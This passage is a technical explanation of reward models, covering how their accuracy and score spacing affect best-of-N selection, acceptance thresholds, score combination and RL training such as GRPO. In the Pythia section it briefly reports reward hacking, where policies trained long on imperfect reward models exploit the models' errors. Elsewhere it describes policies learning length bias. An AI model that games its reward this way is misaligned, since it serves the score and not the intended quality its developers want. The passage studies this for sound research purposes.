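| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation c | Gain, best of 4 | Gain, best of 16 | Gain, best of 64 |
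|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.68 | 2.23 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

At 65% accuracy, best-of-16 improves quality by 0.80 standard deviations out of a possible 1.77, and the response it picks beats a random one about 72% of the time. So a reward model with a lot of paired overlap can still be quite useful for choosing among sampled responses.

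Sampling more responses is a poor substitute for a better reward model. A reward model with 65% accuracy needs about 200 responses to match one with 75% accuracy choosing the best of 16. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation for AI agents that write machine-learning programs and must choose which to keep. A judge that picks the better of two programs 61.5% of the time would need 907 candidates to match a judge with 79.4% accuracy choosing from 8.

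The formula uses accuracy against true quality, but benchmarks usually measure agreement with labels. If 24.5% of the labels favour the worse response, as estimated earlier for HH-RLHF, and the label errors are unrelated to the model's errors, a measured accuracy of 65% means the model orders 79% of pairs correctly. Best-of-16 would then gain 1.41 instead of 0.80.

### Where the calculation fails

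The formula is least reliable for the highest scores. Pairwise accuracy is an average over random pairs, few of which include a very high score, but best-of-N selects only the highest-scoring response. Suppose 1 response in 100 contains invented citations, and the model with 65% accuracy gives these responses its top score although their quality is 2 standard deviations below average. Random pairs rarely include such a response, so accuracy only drops to 64%. But a set of 16 responses includes at least one 15% of the time, and a set of 64 does 47% of the time. The average gain in quality peaks at about 0.44 standard deviations with 8 or 9 responses and falls to 0.39 with 16. With 64 it is −0.39, which is worse than returning the first response without using the reward model.

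The training pairs can also make the ranking of the best responses fragile. Pukdee and colleagues showed that when rejected responses are random samples, the ideal score gap between a very good response and an excellent one is tiny. Small errors are then enough to reorder the responses that best-of-N chooses between.

Quality also doesn't always follow a bell curve, since the answer to a maths problem, for example, is either right or wrong. Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer higher in 69% of pairs containing one correct and one incorrect answer, and both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread. If half of 32 responses are correct, the highest-scoring one will be correct 82% of the time. If only a tenth are correct, that falls to 29%.

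The response that wins most comparisons may not have the highest average score. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program wins 51% of the time, so a model trained on winners should rank it higher, yet its average score is only 0.31.

Lee and colleagues also tested selectors inside three working agents. A fast selector that was right on 56% of pairs lowered the final results of all three. Their own model, with 79.4% accuracy, replaced most test runs and cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5. Two agents' average scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals, and the third's rose from 0.527 to 0.607. The model reads both programs together and outputs a probability for each, so it doesn't produce separate scores that could overlap. All 26 tasks appeared in its training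 data, and its accuracy was 71.5% on pairs where neither program was in that data.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In October 2024, Frick, Li and colleagues ran the most direct early test of which measurements matter. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, they built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), used some of the reward models they had tested to train language models, and asked people to judge the results. The models are now old, but the experiment covers the whole path from a reward model's scores to human votes.

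PPE has two parts. The first contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users write a prompt, see responses from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered 20 chatbots. The second part takes 2,555 prompts from five existing tests with checkable answers, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and following instructions. Each prompt has 32 responses, all from the same language model. These sets resemble the responses a reward model scores in best-of-N more closely than pairs from different chatbots do.

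The researchers dropped every prompt that the language model had answered entirely right or entirely wrong, and most of those with less than 10% or more than 90% correct responses. They then measured three things:

- Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, using five pairs per prompt.
- A best-of-K curve shows how often the highest-scoring of K responses is correct, for K from 1 to 32. A perfect selector would reach 100% at K = 32, because every prompt has at least one correct response.
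- AUC treats the score as a test for correctness. The researchers first rescaled the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, which removes the prompt offsets.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all 128,000 responses. For each prompt, a reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where they collected 12,190 votes.

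| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Accuracy on correct against incorrect | Best-of-K result | Rank correlation with human ranking of chatbots | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 65.0% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 57.9% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 57.3% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 59.7% | 0.69 | 1200 |
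| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 56.7% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 56.6% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 54.7% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 59.8% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 57.4% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response ranged from 56% to 69%, not far above the 50% expected from random scores. A naive baseline that favours longer responses got 46%. Llama's Arena score was 1178 before the extra training, and four of the nine reward models brought no improvement that people noticed. The best one added 38 points. If the scores use the usual Elo scale, the model trained with it would win about 55% of votes against the original.

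On the programming test, many of the best-of-K curves rose at first and then fell, as in the example with invented citations. Frick and colleagues call this over-optimisation, but for some reward models there is a simpler explanation. InternLM2-7B scored the correct program higher in only 44% of pairs, and a model that is wrong more often than right should pick worse programs as K grows, even without unusual errors among its highest scores. The length baseline got only 31% of these pairs right, so the longer program was usually the faulty one, and a reward model that favours long answers will do badly on this test.

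### Which measurements predicted human votes

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores after training. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, and 0.80 when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest prompt categories. They suggest that weak spots matter because a language model in training can exploit them. The average result across the five correctness tests also predicted the Arena scores fairly well, and mathematics was the most informative single test.

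A reward model's ability to rank whole chatbots barely predicted the results of DPO training. This makes sense because each DPO pair contained two responses by one language model to the same prompt, and knowing which chatbot is better on average doesn't help choose between them. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B had the highest rank correlation but the lowest accuracy on single votes. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post about PPE, suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing chatbots.

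The evidence for accuracy is weak, though. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of metric and category, so the best result was likely due partly to chance. In the published scores, overall accuracy on human votes has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena score. This falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which some of the same researchers had built.

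Results on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores. This may be only weak evidence against RewardBench, because the researchers had picked reward models that did well on it, and the remaining differences among top models can easily be noise. They also note that they tested only one language model and one training method, and that methods that generate new responses during training may need reward models with different properties.

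Later evidence that accuracy predicts performance is much clearer for best-of-N than for training. Malik and colleagues report that results on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with best-of-N performance. For reinforcement learning, they found the benchmark helpful but not sufficient, because results could get much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. They also argue that testing such correlations requires new prompts. PPE's correctness prompts come from tests that developers also use to evaluate finished language models, so a reward model and a language model could both score well because both had been trained on the test.

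*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Accuracy had a correlation with performance after RLHF of 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on PPE's human votes, although accuracy on the same kinds of test had looked like a good predictor in 2024. A score that also counted the quality of the written reasons had a correlation of 0.95 on HelpSteer3. The comparison included the paper's own models, which were designed to give good reasons, so the relationship may not be as close for other reward models.

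### Accepting and rejecting responses

Some developers want to return a response only if it is good enough, which means comparing its score with a fixed threshold. Prompt offsets make this unreliable. Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 3, responses to the same prompt differ in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model always ranks responses to the same prompt correctly. The correlation between score and quality across prompts is then only 1/√10, or about 0.32. If a developer accepts responses that score above the overall average, 60% of them are better than average for their prompt, compared with 50% if the developer accepted responses at random.

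Removing the offsets wouldn't solve the problem, because a comparison doesn't record whether either response was any good. The winner may only be the less bad of two. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, therefore let annotators reject both responses, an "outside option" that they borrow from economic models of consumer choice. Each response gets a score R, and the score of the outside option is fixed at 0. With two responses, the probability of choosing the first is

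P(first) = e^R₁ / (1 + e^R₁ + e^R₂),

and the probability of rejecting both is 1 / (1 + e^R₁ + e^R₂). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual choice.

In the rainbow example, the two answers scored 1.2 and 0.4. Under this model, annotators would choose the first 57% of the time, the second 26%, and neither 17%. If both scores were 3 points lower, the shares would be 13%, 6% and 81%. The standard loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap between the scores, which is still 0.8. The new loss also depends on how high the scores are, so it fixes their level for each prompt. A positive score means that people are more likely to accept the response than reject it, by the standard they apply to that kind of prompt, which may be stricter for a tax question than for a limerick.

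The zero point depends on how developers collect the data. Rho and Lee warn against balancing the dataset by adding more rejections. If annotators reject both responses 10% of the time and a developer resamples the data until all three choices are equally common, every score falls by about 1.5, and many acceptable responses drop below zero.

The formula also treats the annotator's reactions to the two responses as independent. But an annotator who rejects one of two nearly identical responses will probably reject the other. If annotators reject both half the time, the model gives each response a score of −0.69, when the correct score is 0. Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable, but it fits worst when the responses are similar, and preference datasets often pair similar responses from one language model.

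Best-of-N makes acceptance harder still. If each unacceptable response to a hard prompt has a 5% chance of scoring above zero by mistake, the best of 32 will do so 81% of the time. Rho and Lee raise the threshold as N grows to compensate. They collect scores from prompts that the language model handles badly, let F(r) be the share of those scores at or below r, and choose the threshold t so that

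F(t)^N = F(0).

In the example, F(0) is 0.95, so for N = 32 the threshold is at the 99.84th percentile, and the best of 32 passes by mistake only 5% of the time.

The researchers tested the method on film reviews. A language model with 270 million parameters continued the opening of a review, and a sentiment classifier rated the true quality from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The researchers simulated the annotators by adding random noise. With a threshold of zero, the number of unacceptable responses that passed rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, although average quality also rose. Adjusting the thresholds and applying them after each of two batches of 16 cut this number to 63.

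The share of acceptable responses that passed fell from 95.4% to 65.7%, so the system rejected 548 acceptable responses to avoid about 150 unacceptable ones. This is not surprising, because the threshold for 32 responses was 0.748 on a scale where true quality can't exceed 1. Nearly all of the reduction in unacceptable responses came from the stricter threshold. When Rho and Lee kept the two batches but left the threshold at zero, 225 unacceptable responses passed, though the system ran 22% faster because it could stop after the first batch. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a usable zero point from simulated choices that follow its own formula, but real annotators' choices may not follow that formula.

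### Comparing systems by their average scores

People also compare two chatbots by averaging a reward model's scores for their responses. Overlap is much less of a problem here, because random errors cancel. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of n scores has a standard error of 1/√n, and the difference between two averages has one of √(2/n). A true difference of 0.1 equals 1.96 standard errors when

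n = 2 × (1.96/0.1)² ≈ 770.

With about 770 responses from each chatbot, a difference of 0.1 would be right at the edge of statistical significance, and a test would still miss it half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,570 responses from each. With a difference this small, the histograms of the two chatbots' scores would share 96% of their area.

Prompt offsets add to the spread only if the chatbots answer different prompts. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 3, the number of responses needed rises from 770 to about 7,700. If both chatbots answer the same prompts, the offsets cancel in each comparison and 770 responses are enough.

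A common, stricter rule of thumb is to treat two systems as different only when their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. For a difference of 0.1, this takes (2 × 1.96/0.1)² ≈ 1,540 responses per system. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) use this rule in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* to define "separability with confidence", the share of pairs of chatbots whose intervals don't overlap. This measures how well a benchmark distinguishes chatbots, not how far apart a reward model scores chosen and rejected responses.

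The researchers' own benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, has 500 difficult prompts. For each prompt, an AI judge compares the chatbot's response with one from a fixed older model twice, swapping their order the second time. The researchers estimate confidence intervals by resampling the judgements at random 100 times and recalculating the results each time.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Pairs of chatbots separated | Agreement with confidence | Rank correlation with human votes |
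|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.93 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 800 | 83.2% | 82.5% | 0.92 |
| MT-Bench | 160 | 22.6% | 26.6% | 0.90 |

"Agreement with confidence" gives a pair of chatbots +1 if the benchmark and human voters both separate the two and agree on the winner, −1 if both separate them but disagree on the winner, and 0 if either fails to separate them. MT-Bench puts the chatbots in nearly the right order but can rarely show that two of them differ, partly because it has only 160 prompts. With that many, two averages have to be 0.31 standard deviations apart for their intervals not to overlap, compared with 0.18 for 500 prompts.

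The choice of prompts also matters, since AlpacaEval has more prompts than Arena-Hard-Auto but separates slightly fewer pairs. Li and colleagues tested this by picking 250 demanding prompts from a collection of real conversations and comparing them with 250 random ones. The demanding prompts separated 86.7% of pairs and the random ones 75.6%. Agreement differed much more, at 88.6% for the demanding prompts and 36.4% for the random ones, so the judge's confident rankings on random prompts were often wrong.

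Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the responses from one chatbot share. If chatbot A is better than B by 0.1, but B writes longer answers and the reward model adds 0.2 for length, B's average score will be 0.1 higher than A's. With 10,000 responses each, that lead is seven standard errors, and more data will make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

When Frick and colleagues used PPE's length baseline to rank the 20 chatbots, it separated 76% of the pairs with confidence, slightly more than GPT-4o mini did as a judge. But its agreement with confidence was only 36%, compared with 92% for GPT-4o mini, so a benchmark can separate systems well by measuring the wrong thing. In contrast, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of single votes, yet it ranked the chatbots almost exactly as people did, so most of its errors must have been unrelated to which chatbot wrote the response.

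### Adding scores with different spreads

Developers often want one score that covers several criteria, and the simplest method is to add up the scores for each criterion. In an invented example, helpfulness scores from one reward model have a standard deviation of 4, and safety scores from another have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1 | 7 |
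| B | 5 | 1 | 6 |

A has the higher sum, although it is only three quarters of a standard deviation more helpful and is four standard deviations less safe. If the two scores are independent, helpfulness accounts for 98% of the variance of the sum. Safety therefore has little effect on the sum, even though the developer gave both criteria equal weight.

The safety scores may have a narrow spread for reasons unrelated to safety. Label noise, disagreement among annotators, early stopping and penalties on large scores all shrink score gaps, while a margin term widens them. Each of these changes how much a criterion counts in a sum, usually unintentionally.

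Dividing each score by its standard deviation corrects for the difference in scale, and in the example B then leads by 4 − 0.75 = 3.25. The result depends on which standard deviation the developer uses. A standard deviation calculated over the whole dataset includes the prompt offsets, which shouldn't affect the weights because they cancel when choosing among responses to one prompt. Suppose one reward model has offsets with a standard deviation of 3, another has none, and both have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts. Dividing by the whole-dataset standard deviation then reduces the first model's within-prompt differences to about a third of the second's.

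Standardising within each prompt avoids this but discards the size of the differences. With only two responses, the better one always gets +1 and the other −1, whether they were 0.01 or 5 points apart. A criterion on which the responses hardly differ then counts as much as one on which they differ a lot, even though the small difference may be pure noise. A sensible compromise is to subtract each prompt's average and divide by a single typical within-prompt spread, calculated over many prompts.

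### The log-sigmoid transformation

Another approach converts each score into a probability before combining. Choose a reference score for each criterion, such as the score of an ordinary response to the same prompt, and replace the score r with

log σ(r − reference).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − reference) is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference on that criterion. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the response beats the reference on every criterion.

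With references of 4 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, response A gets −0.02 for helpfulness and −1.31 for safety, a total of −1.33. B gets −0.31 for each, a total of −0.63. These totals correspond to a 26% probability of winning on both criteria for A and 53% for B. The transformation favours B because it flattens high scores. Raising A's helpfulness from 8 to 12 would add less than 0.02, so no amount of extra helpfulness can make up for the weak safety score. With a single criterion, the transformation doesn't change which response best-of-N picks, because it keeps the responses in the same order.

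Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt also removes the offset. The outside option could do this without a second response, because a reward model trained with it already has a meaningful zero.

However, the formula assumes that the scores are on the correct scale. If noisy labels had shrunk the two safety scores from −1 and 1 to −0.2 and 0.2, the difference between their transformed values would fall from 1.00 to 0.20. That reduction is appropriate when two reward models estimate the same preference, because the one with noisier labels should count for less. But if they measure different criteria, noisy safety labels don't make safety less important, so a developer would need to correct the scale before combining the scores. They could, for instance, use held-out pairs with reliable labels to check that a response scoring 1 point higher is preferred 73% of the time.

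### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models that are meant to measure the same thing, in the hope that their errors cancel. This helps less when the errors are more correlated. In the normal model used for best-of-N, averaging the standardised scores of five models that are each 65% accurate gives 77% accuracy if their errors are independent. Accuracy is 69% if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, and 65.5% if the correlation is 0.9, which is barely better than a single model. Reward models trained on the same data, like the ten that Wang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, tend to share biases, so averaging them probably helps less than averaging models from different developers.

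PPE tests how much combining AI judges improves accuracy. On human votes, the best ensemble had an accuracy of 68.6%, compared with 67.7% for the best single judge. The gain was 1.4 points on instruction-following prompts and 1.0 on mathematics, but the ensemble did slightly worse on code. The overall gain may be small partly because voters disagree, which limits the accuracy any judge can reach. The judges also shared a bias toward longer responses, which averaging does not remove. Among the pairs where people preferred the shorter response, the ensemble's accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 59.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro alone. Several reward models scored below 40% on these pairs.

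Some developers take the median or the lowest score instead of the average, to protect against a response that one model mistakenly scores too high. If three models give a response 1, 1 and 9, the average is 3.7, while the median and the minimum are both 1. These rules require the models' scores to be comparable, even when choosing among responses to a single prompt. Suppose the first model's scores for a prompt run from 5 to 9 and the second's from 0 to 2. The minimum always comes from the second model, so the first has no influence on the choice. With an average, the difference in level wouldn't affect the ranking, but the first model's wider spread would still give it more weight.

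## Training a language model on closely spaced scores

Best-of-N only needs the right ranking, but reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the differences between scores. In policy-gradient training, the usual method, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. A response's advantage is its score minus the average for that prompt. Training adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The policy then writes new responses and the cycle repeats. Most developers also penalise the policy for moving away from the model it started as, so training maximises

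average score − λ × KL divergence,

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If every response to a prompt gets nearly the same score, every advantage is close to zero and the policy barely changes.

### Reward variance

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues measure this closeness by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy would give to one prompt. It is directly related to score gaps. Let r and r′ be the scores of two independently sampled responses, and let μ be the average score. Then

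E[(r − r′)²] = E[(r − μ)²] + E[(r′ − μ)²] = 2 × reward variance,

because the cross term averages to zero. The reward variance is therefore half the mean squared score gap between two sampled responses. A variance of 0.111 corresponds to a typical gap of √0.222 = 0.47, and a variance of 0.630 to a typical gap of 1.12. Both responses answer the same prompt, so prompt offsets cancel. A reward model can have heavily overlapping pooled histograms and still have plenty of reward variance.

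A simple policy shows why low variance slows training. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each possible response, and a larger number makes that response more likely. The slope of the average score with respect to response y's number is

(probability of y) × (score of y − average score).

The squares of these slopes add up to at most the variance of the scores, so the gradient is never longer than the scores' standard deviation.

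A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out for language models that produce text one token at a time. They show that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow fast. The time needed for a given improvement is then at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

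The constant depends on λ, the network, the maximum response length and the size of the improvement. The bound applies to improvement in true quality as well as in the reward model's score. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound by a factor of 10.

Actual training can be much slower than the bound. Suppose there is no KL penalty and we divide every score by 31.6, which cuts the variance by a factor of 1,000. Every gradient also shrinks by a factor of 31.6, so with a very small learning rate, training takes 31.6 times as long. Raising the learning rate by the same factor would undo the change completely, so the researchers put all reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances.

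With a KL penalty, narrow score gaps also affect the final policy. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the original odds between two responses by e^(score gap/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds by about 3,000, while a gap of 0.08 multiplies them by only 2.2, however long training lasts. When label noise shrinks all the gaps by the same factor, it changes the final policy in the same way as a stronger penalty.

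### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Accuracy depends on the order of the scores and reward variance depends on their spacing, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and still produce very low reward variance. Suppose the policy almost always gives one of three responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, in the right order. It also gives −1 to a terrible response that the policy never writes. All four responses are ranked correctly, but the three that the policy usually writes have nearly the same score, so the policy learns very little from the scores.

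Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses, and another reward model gives one excellent response a score of 1 and all the others 0. It separates only the 0.2% of pairs that include the excellent response. But if the policy already writes that response 5% of the time, training will quickly make it more common. Razin and colleagues prove that for any initial policy of the simple kind above, there are an accurate and an inaccurate reward model that differ in this way. Training with the inaccurate model takes time at most proportional to 1 divided by the initial probability of the excellent response, while training with the accurate one can take arbitrarily long.

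A more general version of the theorem shows that at almost any level of accuracy, a language model learns quickly from some reward models and slowly from others, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

The same reward model can also suit one policy and not another. If a second policy writes the excellent response only 0.1% of the time, its reward variance is 0.001, compared with 0.0475 for the first, because nearly all its responses score 0. The researchers prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy, even when all the initial policies are equally good on average.

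### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. Human judgements would have been expensive, so they treated the scores of the reward model ArmoRM as the true quality of each response and used them to relabel UltraFeedback. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs of responses that the policy had written. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

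| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

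They trained the policy with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score but doesn't divide by the spread of the scores. The compressed reward model ranked every pair correctly, but training on it improved true quality significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models, whose accuracy on the policy's responses was 59% to 66%. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly.

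After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations appear to be based on only six reward models, so the 95% confidence interval for 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. They also depend heavily on the compressed model. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses have a correlation of 0.999, so their results can't separate the two effects. The evidence that variance matters separately comes from the models that ranked responses perfectly but improved the policy slowly.

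A further experiment shows that high reward variance isn't enough to improve true quality. The researchers trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score of the four, but it had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in the scores it assigned. True quality didn't rise to match, because the reward model was inaccurate. The reward model that gave the best true quality differed from policy to policy, as the theory predicts.

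These results all concern early training. The main runs lasted six epochs, and the policies had at most about 3 billion parameters. When training continued long enough with an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun exploiting the reward model's errors (reward hacking). Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given level of true quality while staying closer to the initial policy. Developers planning long runs therefore have more reason to care about accuracy than these correlations suggest.

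*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured gradients directly while training AI agents on tasks such as planning and web navigation. The researchers sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The gradient from the rewards grew steadily with variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a similar term that keeps responses varied was the same in every group. On low-variance prompts, these two terms therefore had more influence than the rewards. The researchers argue that this is why some agents drift towards stock reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on the prompt.

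### Dividing by the group's spread

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, removes the effect of variance on the size of the update. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and sets

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give exactly the same advantages. With only two responses, the higher-scoring one always gets the same advantage, whether it leads by 0.001 or 5.

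*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case. If seven of eight responses have equal scores and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35. However small the lead, these are the same advantages that one right answer and seven wrong ones would get. The calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one used in the example above. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this does little to limit the advantages. With a constant of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, they shrink by only 1%.

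This can do harm because differences in score don't always reflect differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each score as true quality plus an error. Suppose quality and error are normally distributed, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt. On prompt A, the responses' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, so quality accounts for 99% of the variance in the scores and the reward model orders 97% of pairs correctly. On prompt B, true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so quality accounts for 20% of the variance and the reward model orders 65% of pairs correctly.

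Without the division, the squared advantages on prompt A are about 80 times as large as those on prompt B. The division makes them the same size, so the policy learns as much from prompt B, where four fifths of the variance is error, as from prompt A, where almost none is.

Random errors partly cancel over many prompts, but a shared bias, such as one towards longer responses, doesn't. If the responses to a prompt are about equally good, their order depends on length, and the division gives that order full weight. When this happens on many prompts, the policy learns to write longer responses.

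### Experiments with and without the division

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses to each. Athene-RM-8B, one of the better reward models in the PPE tests, scored the responses. They ran GRPO with and without the division, then did the same for two variants that also reward a response for differing from the others in its group. GPT-4o judged the results.

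| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, with division | AlpacaEval 2.0, without | Arena-Hard creative writing, with division | Arena-Hard creative writing, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality and varied wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality and varied meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division improved five of the six results. The Arena-Hard figures have margins of error of roughly 3 to 4 points, so no single comparison on that test is conclusive, but the AlpacaEval gains are consistent. The policies also gave more varied answers without the division.

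On mathematics problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, Li and colleagues found that the division made little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K. Removing both the division and a correction for response length gave final accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The gain over standard GRPO is about as large as the difference between the two runs.

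Results from mathematics and programming reveal little about whether dividing by a group's standard deviation is safe with a reward model. In those fields a checker marks each answer 0 or 1, so a group can't have a tiny spread unless all its marks are equal. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation is always between 0.354 and 0.535, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.51. With a reward model's scores, the factor has no such limit. The checker also makes few errors for the division to amplify.

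### Win rates instead of scores

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained FLUX.1-dev, which generates images from text. With one reward model, scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The researchers blame what they call an illusory advantage, which arises because images generated for the same prompt get nearly equal scores, and dividing by the spread within each group turns the tiny differences into large advantages. The reward model with the smaller spread within groups failed sooner, which fits this explanation, but two reward models are too few to establish it.

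They replaced the scores with win rates. A model that takes two images as input compares every pair in the group, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As a control, they also used UnifiedReward's ordinary scores to pick the winner of each comparison.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
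| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The researchers conclude that changing from scores to win rates is the key to stable training, and the control did drift much less towards dark images. But the change accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench and 0.85 of the 3.25 gained on GenEval. The rest came from using the pairwise model.

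Win rates don't solve the problem of near ties either. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 become win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. *Pref-GRPO* still divides by the spread, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Unless scores tie, win rates calculated from them have the same spread in every group, whether the images are nearly identical or very different.

The conversion does reduce the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, the highest possible advantage falls from 2.47 to 1.43. An image that scores far above the rest because of a quirk in the reward model therefore has less influence, which may explain why the drift decreased. If the pairwise model judges close pairs more reliably, there is also less error to amplify. Training tolerated some errors in the comparisons. When the researchers reversed 10% of the outcomes at random, the UniGenBench result fell from 69.46 to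 67.92, still well above the result from training on scores.

Pairwise comparison takes more computation. Eight images need 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, which raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. With 16 images, that time rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

The average win rate in a group is also always one half if there are no ties, however good the policy becomes, so developers need another measure of progress. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that when a response's reward depends on the others in its group, as a win rate does, GRPO trains the policy to make each response beat the others instead of raising the group's total reward. This is intended for win rates, but it can cancel much or all of the intended effect of a reward that encourages varied responses.

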